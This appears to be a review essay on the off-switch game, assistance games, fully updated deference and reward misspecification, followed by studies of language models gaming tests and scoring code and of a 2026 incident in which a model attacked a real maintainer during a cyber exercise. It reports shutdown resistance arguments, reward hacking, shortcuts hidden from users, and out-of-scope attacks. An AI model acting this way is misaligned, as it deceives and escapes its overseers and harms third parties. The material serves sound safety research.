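Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this idea to a small model. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U, and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the robot off. A rational person allows the action only if U is positive, so the robot's three options are worth

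acting: E[U]

switching off: 0

deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. Since max(U, 0) is never below U and never below 0, deferring is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

Suppose the drink robot is about to spend the household's budget on a year's supply of coffee. The purchase is worth +10 if "prefers coffee" is right and −10 if "prefers tea" is right, and the robot gives "prefers coffee" a probability of 60%. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is worth 4 more because the person would stop the purchase if it was a mistake and otherwise allow it.

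The gain depends on her decision carrying information about U. If a coin toss decided whether the purchase went ahead, waiting would be worth only 1 (half of 2), so the robot would do better to act.

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to any beliefs the robot might have and to a person who chooses wrongly with a set probability. If she errs with probability e and the robot gives "prefers coffee" a probability of p, then

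acting: 10 × (2p − 1)

deferring: 10 × (p − e)

Deferring is better than acting if 1 − p is greater than e, which means that the robot considers itself more likely to be wrong than she is. (The rule is this simple only because the possible gain and loss are the same size.)

| What the robot believes | Acting | Deferring to someone who never errs | Deferring to someone who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
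| +10 with 60% probability, otherwise −10 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| +10 with 95% probability, otherwise −10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| +10 for certain | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

With an error rate of 5%, the robot stops deferring once it is more than 95% sure. If it starts with equal odds, it passes 95% as soon as its log contains three more coffees than teas.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar result for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

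gain from deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot)

S is the average rate at which her probability of approving rises with U, so it measures how well her decisions track what is good for her. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. As σ approaches zero, the first term disappears and the robot has nothing to gain from waiting.

A designer can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In their calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that, when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

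### Certain and wrong

An agent can become almost certain of a false hypothesis because the alternatives on its list fit the evidence even worse. Suppose the robot is certain that the coffee purchase is worth +10 when it is really worth −10. By the robot's calculation, deferring to someone who never errs gains nothing, and deferring to someone who errs 5% of the time loses 0.5 on average. In fact, acting would lose 10, while deferring to the second person would lose only 0.5 on average.

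The robot will also misinterpret any attempt to stop it. It assigns zero probability to the purchase being bad, so it can only conclude that the person made a mistake. If it estimates her error rate from these stops, each one makes her seem less reliable and gives the robot less reason to wait next time. A model check could reveal the problem, because at an error rate of 5%, ten stops in ten proposals would have a probability of about 10^-13. But the off-switch game includes no such check, and the robot's choice depends only on its posterior and its model of the person.

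Even with a wide posterior, an agent will defer only if it is uncertain whether the proposed action is good or bad. The robot arm's hypotheses may differ about the table and the laptop, but none of them includes distance from people. If a short cut past someone's face saves time and changes nothing else the arm measures, it will score better under every hypothesis. The arm could be very unsure which hypothesis is right and still see no benefit in waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effects of misspecification to future work.

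### A sign error

Carey examined those effects in a series of small games. A parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The formula is correct in 90% of robots. In the other 10%, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the risky path at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

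Both values are greater than 1, so a faulty robot takes the risky path whatever the person orders and whatever it believes about θ. The resulting loss of 50 in 5% of games contributes −2.5 to the expected result. Even if the person handles every other case perfectly, the expected result is −1.05.

Carey then adds a shutdown command that the person can give on the risky path. The faulty robot ignores it, because it expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from shutting down. It is uncertain about its objective, but only about how good the risky path is. When θ is 1, the possibilities it considers do not include the true value of −50.

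Carey tries several repairs:

| Repair | What the faulty robot does | Can the person expect a positive result? |
|---|---|---|
| Program every robot to obey the shutdown command | Shuts down | Yes, for example 0.9 |
| The same, but a path leads around the place where the command works | Takes that path | No, it is negative |
| Also give a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so do the working robots | No, it is 0 |
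| Make shutting down worth as much as continuing, when avoiding the command costs a little | Shuts down | Yes, for example 0.9 |
| The same, when avoiding the command gains a little | Avoids the command | No, it is negative |

The person achieves an average of 0.9 by always ordering the safe path first and a shutdown second. Working robots take the safe path and earn 1, while faulty ones ignore the first order and then shut down, earning 0. Since she knows θ, she could raise the average to 1.45 with the first repair by ordering the risky path whenever θ is 0. Carey considers the last row realistic because a robot might find another use for the physical parts or computing power of its shutdown mechanism.

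The guarantees of deference assume that the agent has the correct posterior over θ. Carey argues that they hold in practice only if the agent is uncertain about everything that could matter and its approximations have no serious bugs. But an off switch is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, so Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify rigorously and that works even if the rest of the program contains large errors. The module must be able to override the agent's actions. The agent must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and must have a small incentive to keep it.

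The override does not depend on what the agent believes, but the incentives do. A wrong objective can distort those incentives, as when the faulty robot takes the path around the command. Carey thinks an assistance game could describe a system that meets all these requirements, but does not construct one.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A designer may also be able to prevent false certainty. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what she wants, rather than as a definition of it. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps with grass and dirt, and never thinks of lava. A robot that takes her function literally may drive into lava.

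The proposed robot assumes that Alice chose a function that worked well where she tested it:

P(stated reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × true reward earned in the test environment by following the stated reward)

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true reward. Since the test maps contained no lava, Alice's function is equally likely whether the true reward penalises lava heavily or ignores it. Her function therefore doesn't change the robot's prior belief about lava.

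The robot must also plan in a way that uses this uncertainty. Suppose its posterior makes crossing lava equally likely to be worth −10 or +10. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava whenever that route is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample reward functions from its posterior and choose the path whose lowest reward across the sample is highest.

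In simulations, this robot entered lava substantially less often than one that took the stated reward literally. It also avoided lava when two sensors that had agreed about every kind of ground on the original maps gave conflicting readings on the new ones. One sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, so the robot went to the real target, where both agreed. The method still worked when the robot had no label for lava and only 50 raw measurements of each map cell.

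The method worked less well when the robot first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target and then evaluated the label. It labelled some lava cells as the target, and both the cautious and the literal robot did worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that, in general, the method can't be expected to perform well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that records only the red, green and blue values of the ground and whose reward must be a weighted sum of those values. Brown is roughly a mixture of red and green, so any weights that penalise both red lava and green grass will also penalise brown dirt. No weights can express what Alice wants, so every reward function in the robot's posterior is wrong.

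The robot arm doesn't measure its distance from people, so it also detects nothing unfamiliar when someone steps closer. When the method works, the robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer further questions.

### Fully updated deference

A robot that can ask questions may eventually have no reason to defer. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the coffee example, deferring to someone who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.5. Disabling the switch and learning for certain what she prefers before deciding would be worth 6, so the robot would do this if the investigation reduced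 that value by less than 0.5.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned this possibility into a general objection, the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a deliberately absurd example. An AI considers three hypotheses about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI rules out blue paperclips and now considers the other two hypotheses equally likely.

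Suppose the best outcome under the right hypothesis scores 100 and making the wrong product scores 0. If people switched the AI off and pursued their own aims, the outcome would score 70 under whichever hypothesis is right.

| The AI's options | Expected score by its own beliefs |
|---|---|
| Make only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 |
| Let people switch it off | 70 |
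| Resist, find out which product they want, then make it | 100, minus the cost of finding out |

The AI would let people switch it off if it didn't have the last option, but with that option it resists. It could then ask people for their favourite colour, hear "red", and fill the world with red paperclips. The people wanted none of the three products, but their answers could not raise the probability of an objective missing from the AI's prior.

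The AI has a reason to avoid shutdown even before it finishes learning, if it can foresee that it will learn enough to act well by its own standards. Making people's wishes impossible to learn would not keep it deferring either, because uncertainty makes an agent wait only as long as it expects to learn something from waiting. An agent that expects no further information acts on the average of its hypotheses, just as the drink robot would buy the coffee at 60% confidence if the person's decision gave it no information.

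The argument has different consequences if the prior includes the true objective and the AI's model of people is accurate enough to find it. The AI may still refuse to shut down, but its refusal would usually serve people's interests, since staying on and learning leads to a better outcome by the true objective. Such an AI would have the right goal without being open to correction. A defender of assistance games can therefore reply that the paperclip example depends on giving the true objective zero probability. If the prior includes the true objective, refusing is harmful only when the AI is mistaken about the consequences, and more capable AIs should make fewer mistakes. That last claim is open to doubt, because developers may select systems for effective action more than for accurate beliefs.

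With a wrong prior, greater capability doesn't help. The AI judges a shutdown by its own hypotheses, so a harmful refusal looks correct to it. Once it has learned all it can, it resists correction just as an AI with a fixed wrong objective would. The defender's reply also sets aside the case that makes an off switch valuable. People often want AI systems to accept correction because they doubt that anyone can write a prior that leads to the right values, or that behaviour contains enough information to identify them. Uncertainty could still help while an AI has much left to learn from people, and it might be enough if models of human behaviour improved as fast as AI systems did.

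Astral Codex Ten also published an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a leading proponent of assistance games. Russell objected that the AI in the example could be certain of something so wrong only if its prior excluded all but a few absurd objectives. He added that "keep observing" is an action the AI could propose, and that the AI would ask permission for it unless it was guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain.

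Russell also argued that a small error might be tolerable. If the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that would give people 99.9% of the value, people would probably still be far better off than they would be through their own efforts. Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that could not be corrected.

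The drink robot shows that this doesn't require an absurd prior, since it became almost certain of a reasonable but wrong hypothesis. Russell's figure of 99.9% also describes results, which can be much worse than the similarity of two objectives suggests. For example, an objective that includes nine of the ten things a person cares about gives an agent no reason to protect the tenth. But Yudkowsky's reply is a judgement about the rules people know how to write, and the argument about deference doesn't establish it. The harm a wrong objective does also depends on what the agent can do, and a robot that only serves drinks can do little harm.

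### Later versions of the game

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. It can see whether the code is legacy or modern, and the person can see which version of the operating system she has. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

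| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she still approves only on version 2.0, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So even when the assistant has the right objective and the user is perfectly rational, it should sometimes act without asking her.

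Giving the person more information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the person sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant always asks. If she sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one of the two types of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3.

These results assume that the person and the assistant share the same payoffs and both know the structure of the game, so the true objective is never missing from the assistant's hypotheses. Garber and colleagues note that a payoff function may fail to capture everything a person cares about. In that case, an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise the payoff may be doing something the person would not want.

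*AssistanceZero* shows that assistance games can work on a much larger scale. Its assistant helps build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. A neural network predicts the person's actions and the rewards, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. A simulated person working alone completed 70.8% of a house with 200 building actions. Together, the simulated person and the assistant completed 79.8%, and the person used 158 actions. Real participants also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

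The assistant was tested on houses it had not seen before, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, and a house is the only kind of goal it can represent. It earns a point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each incorrect change. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others. If she had broken the block because she wanted to build that wall herself, the assistant could only have treated that as evidence about the shape of the house. The experiments did not test goals the assistant cannot represent, or whether it would let someone switch it off.

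Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, no longer relies on uncertainty to produce deference. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores. From the largest weight to the smallest, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Waiting scores +1 on the first and acting without approval scores −1, a difference of 2α₁, where α₁ is the first weight. The designer chooses weights for which

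2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

where B is the largest size the task reward can have. The right-hand side is the most that acting could gain on truthfulness, reversibility and the task together, so the agent waits whatever it believes about the task. With a large enough B, this would include Carey's sign error. The agent would still want to take the risky path, but it would ask first.

This design limits the damage from a missing objective, but the person still has to detect that it is missing. Nayebi proves that accepting correction does not by itself make an agent beneficial. The guarantee of benefit in a single step assumes that the person switches the agent off whenever the task's expected value, given what she knows, is negative. If a harmful plan looks good to her, she will approve it. The guarantee is weaker for tasks with many steps. Its lower bound on the benefit is never above zero, because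 it starts from the lowest expected task reward minus the highest possible one.

Nayebi also considers agents that learn the five scores imperfectly, and defines "objective misspecification" as the largest difference, ε, between the learned total and the true one. If the agent plans perfectly, its chance of acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible in a single step is at most 4 × C × ε, where C depends on the weights. This bound is useful for small errors in the scores, but not for an agent that mistakes acting for waiting, much as Carey's other faulty robot recorded two different actions as one. The learned total would then be wrong by about 2α₁, and the bound would be greater than 4, so it would not limit the probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

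## Do language models and learned reward models notice a wrong objective?

Nayebi's guarantee depends on how accurately an agent has learned its scores. Developers of language models also depend on accurately learned scores, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They usually show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a neural network, called the reward model, to predict these choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

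Either a learned reward model or a language model could show that the objective is wrong. The reward model might indicate that one of its scores is unreliable, and the language model might detect that a score, a test or an instruction conflicts with what people want.

The reward model's task is closer to the drink robot's, since it infers an objective from choices. It scores each answer and uses the noisy-choice formula, with β fixed at 1, to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. The score is a single number, so it doesn't show whether the reward model learned it from thousands of similar comparisons or is extrapolating to an unfamiliar kind of answer. Training then steers the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

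### Disagreement between copies

Reward models trained on the same human choices but with different random seeds should agree where the data determine the score and disagree where they don't, so disagreement could serve as a warning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained five networks from scratch on general text, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. On familiar kinds of summaries, the 25 largest reward models matched people's choices about 71% of the time, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

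On other material they diverged. When two reward models from different starting networks each picked the best of 16 candidate answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Training a language model against one reward model widened the disagreement further. Combining five reward models helped: summaries with the highest average score beat the original language model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. (A larger reward model did the judging.)

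But the copies also shared some errors, and they did not disagree on those. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After training against the five combined reward models, about half of the assistant's answers contained them. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

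A little arithmetic shows why disagreement cannot reveal such errors. Write each copy's score as

score = true quality + error shared by all copies + this copy's own error

Averaging scores across several copies of a reward model shrinks the errors specific to each copy, but not the error they share. The spread between copies measures only the specific errors. Suppose a bad answer has a true quality of 0 and a shared error of 2, and five copies score it 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. A better answer has a true quality of 1 and no shared error, and its scores are 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.8. The bad answer's average score is higher by 1. Subtracting the standard deviation from each average, as a cautious rule might, increases that lead to about 1.5, because the bad answer's scores vary less. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble with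 a shared bias grows, training against it converges on the behaviour that its biased average rewards.

Five drink robots that all ignored the hour would likewise agree to bring coffee in the evening, because the right objective is missing from the class they share. A large neural network may well be able to express the right scores, but often many other sets of scores fit the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. Disagreement between copies of the network can reveal it only if the copies learn different scores.

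### Distance and confidence

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble score borderline answers differently but extrapolate in the same way to answers far from the training data. They recommend signals that measure this distance directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes this approach, comparing the features of a new answer with those of answers the language model gave before reward training. It penalises new answers that lie far from the original ones in directions where the originals varied little. Such a penalty might have slowed the drift towards lists. But it would also penalise an unusually good answer and would not flag errors in the scores of familiar ones.

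Other work gives each score a margin of uncertainty. In *RewardUQ* (2026), a reward model counts as confident about a comparison if the intervals around the two scores don't overlap. If the scores are 2 and 1, for example, the model is confident with a margin of 0.3 on each side but not with a margin of 0.6. Confident mistakes are the most dangerous outcome, so the study ranks methods by how often they are confident when right and penalises confidence when they are wrong. The network's size and starting point mattered most. *RewardUQ* concludes that many earlier studies would have done better to start from a network already tuned for scoring answers.

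The largest reported reductions in reward hacking come from simpler settings than language. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to a reward when either the networks or the human raters disagree about it. In small decision tasks and simulated physical control, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods. For language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses intervals to reduce the influence of unreliable scores, and reports better calibration and less reward hacking on three preference datasets.

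Calibration in these studies means agreement with the preferences recorded in the data. If the raters preferred flattering answers to accurate ones, a reward model could learn to reward flattery, predict their choices perfectly and be justifiably confident in its predictions. Its uncertainty is about what raters would choose, which can differ from what they want, just as the shopper's purchase differed from her taste in peanuts.

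### Tests that contradict the task

A language model can in principle go further, because it can read the task and compare it with the measure of success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) puts the two in conflict. It takes programming tasks with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a solution gives the right output, and alters the tests to contradict the written description. One task asks for a function that counts certain numbers between 10 and 20. The correct count is 2, but the altered test demands 3. In the main experiments, the prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. Any solution that passes the altered tests must violate the description, so the pass rate measures cheating.

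GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects when the researchers had changed one expected value in the tests, and on 54% when they had added a test that contradicted another. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one changed value. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so these rates are for 2025 systems.

Some of the methods suggest that the models had noticed the conflict between the tests and the description. A model might write a program that gives the answer a faulty test requires for that test alone and follows the description everywhere else. Other models redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded, or counted how often a test had called the function and changed the answer accordingly. A model seems unlikely to write such code if it believes an ordinary solution would pass.

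When the researchers let the models end a task by requesting human intervention, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory software tests fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. GPT-5 could apparently recognise most of the faulty tasks, but had often carried on when it had no separate option to stop. Scores on the original, sound tasks fell only slightly, so the drop in cheating was not simply due to models giving up on every task.

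Prompt wording also affected cheating, though less on large tasks. On the short puzzles with contradictory tests, the strictest of four prompts cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the software projects, a strict prompt reduced it only from 66% to 54%.

### What models write about their shortcuts

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a task in which the model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" in all ten attempts.

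The question itself may hint that something is wrong, but o3's recognition of a wrong objective still varied by task. On some other tasks where it had hacked the score, it reliably answered that its actions matched the user's intention. In one of METR's tasks, instructions to solve it as intended, or not to cheat, barely reduced the hacking, and o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt described the work as helping scientists. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, found that o3 hacked in all ten runs and that clearer instructions again failed to stop it, but adding a line about the situation reduced the number of hacked runs to three.

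An agent's own notes give better evidence of what it notices without being asked. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks for agents built on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another language model classified the agents' writing in 681 runs that ended in reward hacking. In 291 runs, the agent named the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. In 113, about one in six, it explicitly questioned whether the method was valid. Naming a shortcut is weak evidence that the agent recognized a problem, since an agent that thinks the shortcut is legitimate also has reason to describe it.

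*Tmax* (2026) contains a clearer case. An agent had to break a cipher using a particular kind of attack, but instead imported the secret key from the cipher's own code. It wrote that its solution "cheats" and needed fixing, then noted that the task did not forbid access to the key and submitted the solution anyway. One example cannot show how common this is. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a related pattern in long, difficult tasks, where agents often take shortcuts without making them clear to the user, so nobody learns of any doubts in the agents' working notes.

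Training models to reason may make them more likely both to exploit a flawed scoring method and to point out the flaw. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports tests in eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, a file that should have contained a task was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed, read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of the missing article. In four pairs of models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of this kind of exploitation by 32% to 170%. The trained models also pointed out more often that they could get a high score without doing the task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether these models noticed this more often or only wrote down what the earlier versions had also noticed.

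### Asking a model to repair its instructions

In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) had models look for the flaw and remove it. Each model received a writing task and a rubric, a list of rules for judging the text. Gallego had hidden a piece of code in the rubric under which any text containing an arbitrary word would get the maximum score. The model first wrote a response and explained why it was good under the rubric. It then had to rewrite the rubric in light of all this, and finally wrote a new response under its own version. The table shows how often the arbitrary word appeared, over 48 tasks per model.

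| Model | Original rubric | With an instruction not to game it | After revising the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 67% | 62% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 46% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 19% | 8% |
| Mistral Small | 57% | 50% | 0% |

Writing quality, scored with the original rubric, stayed the same or rose. In a smaller test with programming agents, the planted rule required every text to end with a question. Revision cut average compliance with the rule from 69% to zero across eight tasks for each of two models.

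The models could evidently tell that the planted rule did not belong. But the procedure required them to revise the rubric, so it did not test whether they would have raised the problem unprompted. The planted rule was also an odd extra instruction, which a model can delete without knowing what the user wants. The robot arm's objective, by contrast, left out the distance to the person and contained nothing odd.

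### Reporting an objective learned in training

In all these tests, the faulty measure was in the prompt or the files. An objective acquired in training isn't written anywhere the model can read, so the model would have to report on its own tendencies. Researchers have tried many methods to get models to do this.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked, then gave it a hidden objective to pursue alongside the user's task without a monitor catching it. When questioned, the model tended to confess the hidden objective despite pressure to conceal it, so its honesty about small errors carried over to something more serious. But the model had been assigned the hidden objective, so it only had to disclose something it had read.

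Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied behaviours implanted by training, such as giving harmful advice only on a certain topic. Their small trained add-on makes the model describe its hidden behaviour in plain language. It detected all seven implanted behaviours. An earlier method missed some of them and consistently reported wrong ones instead, and the add-on roughly halved the rate of such false reports. The new method needs the data that produced the behaviour as well as the model, so an auditor could use it more easily than the model could on its own.

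A model can describe itself correctly without self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with predictions from the average behaviour of other models. After one round of training, a model's self-descriptions became more accurate, but so did the predictions, which used no information from it, because its behaviour had become more typical. The study finds that most self-descriptions are generic in this way. They would be least informative about unusual faults, which auditors most need to find.

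### Recognising harm and continuing

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the internet. The model was supposed to attack only a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It described the people it targeted as "personas" in the exercise.

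In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported a replay of this case without a real internet connection in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They stopped the record just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

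With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.1, also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they called the attack harmful. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three models.

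The models may judge the harm correctly and proceed regardless, or they may make that judgement only when asked. Depending on the model, they mentioned harm to real people or systems in their written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. This favours the second explanation for many of the runs, although written reasoning may omit part of what drives a model's behaviour.

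When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often argued badly. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent. Human programmers who use such assistants have these files too, so the file was weak evidence. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training for task completion causes it. A check whose errors all favour continuing is worse than one that errs at random, because random errors would stop some of the attacks.

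The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios with the same temptation.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
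| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons, and only Opus 5.5 mainly cited the limits of the task. Its restraint is hard to interpret, because the newer Claude models recognised far more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that it correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

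### Having the right objective without pursuing it

The robot arm could not represent a preference for distance, so no question would have elicited the right answer. If a language model's output describes its own plan as harmful, the model clearly can represent something close to the right objective. It has learned a great deal about human intentions from text, but this knowledge does not reliably control what it does, so adding hypotheses about the objective, which would fix the arm, would not fix the language model.

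These experiments therefore test whether a model notices a conflict between things it can read, which is a narrower question than whether an agent can discover that the truth is missing. In ImpossibleBench the prompt contained the correct description, and in the AISI replay it contained the evidence about the maintainer. A woman's unstated wish about how close a machine may come to her face appears in no prompt, and general knowledge of people is only a rough guide to it. A language model could guess that such a wish exists, which the arm could not do, but these tests do not measure how often it would.

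It is also less clear what counts as a language model's own objective. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in the tests. It presumably hacked the tests because training had rewarded similar behaviour. When o3 answers that a plan violates the user's intention, it is judging the plan, and may still be unable to report the tendency that produced the plan.

A developer could at least have a program ask the model the question before each risky step. The replay suggests this could help, since Mythos 5 often answered correctly when it had the evidence. But Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the further the model was into the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, which the evidence did not support.

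## What can an agent do once it suspects that no hypothesis fits?

Suppose a check has led the drink robot to conclude, correctly, that neither of its objectives explains its log. The check doesn't supply a better objective, and the robot still has to decide what to do about the next cup. Researchers have proposed several responses, each with its own drawbacks and assumptions.

| Response | Main cost | What it still assumes |
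|---|---|---|
| Learn less from each observation | Slower learning | The best hypothesis on the list is good enough |
| Hedge against errors in every hypothesis | Lost reward when the hypotheses were fine | The agent can tell a bad outcome from a good one |
| Use hypotheses that leave some things open | Weaker guarantees | One hypothesis is true as far as it goes |
| Add hypotheses | Somebody has to think of them | The longer list contains a good one |
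| Ask a person | Her time and patience | The agent knows when to ask, and she answers well |

### Learning less from the data

An agent that distrusts its hypotheses can give each observation less weight. Tempered updating does this by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior of θ is proportional to P(θ) × P(data | θ)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. With η = 0.1, the drink robot's 100 orders produce odds of 4², or 16 to 1, in favour of "prefers coffee" instead of a trillion to one. The robot is less sure, so it has more reason to ask. But tempering only slows the growth of confidence, and after 1,000 orders in the same proportions the odds would again be a trillion to one.

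To choose η, Grünwald and van Ommen propose a method called SafeBayes. It tries several values, such as 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and goes through the data in order for each. Before every observation it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones, and then it adds a penalty:

penalty = the posterior average of −log P(observation | θ)

SafeBayes picks the η with the smallest total penalty. It differs from ordinary Bayesian scoring only in taking the logarithm before averaging. Suppose the robot gives its two objectives equal probability and the person orders coffee. The ordinary score averages the two predictions, 80% and 20%, and gives a penalty of −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69. SafeBayes penalises each objective separately, by 0.22 and 1.61, and averages the penalties to get 0.92.

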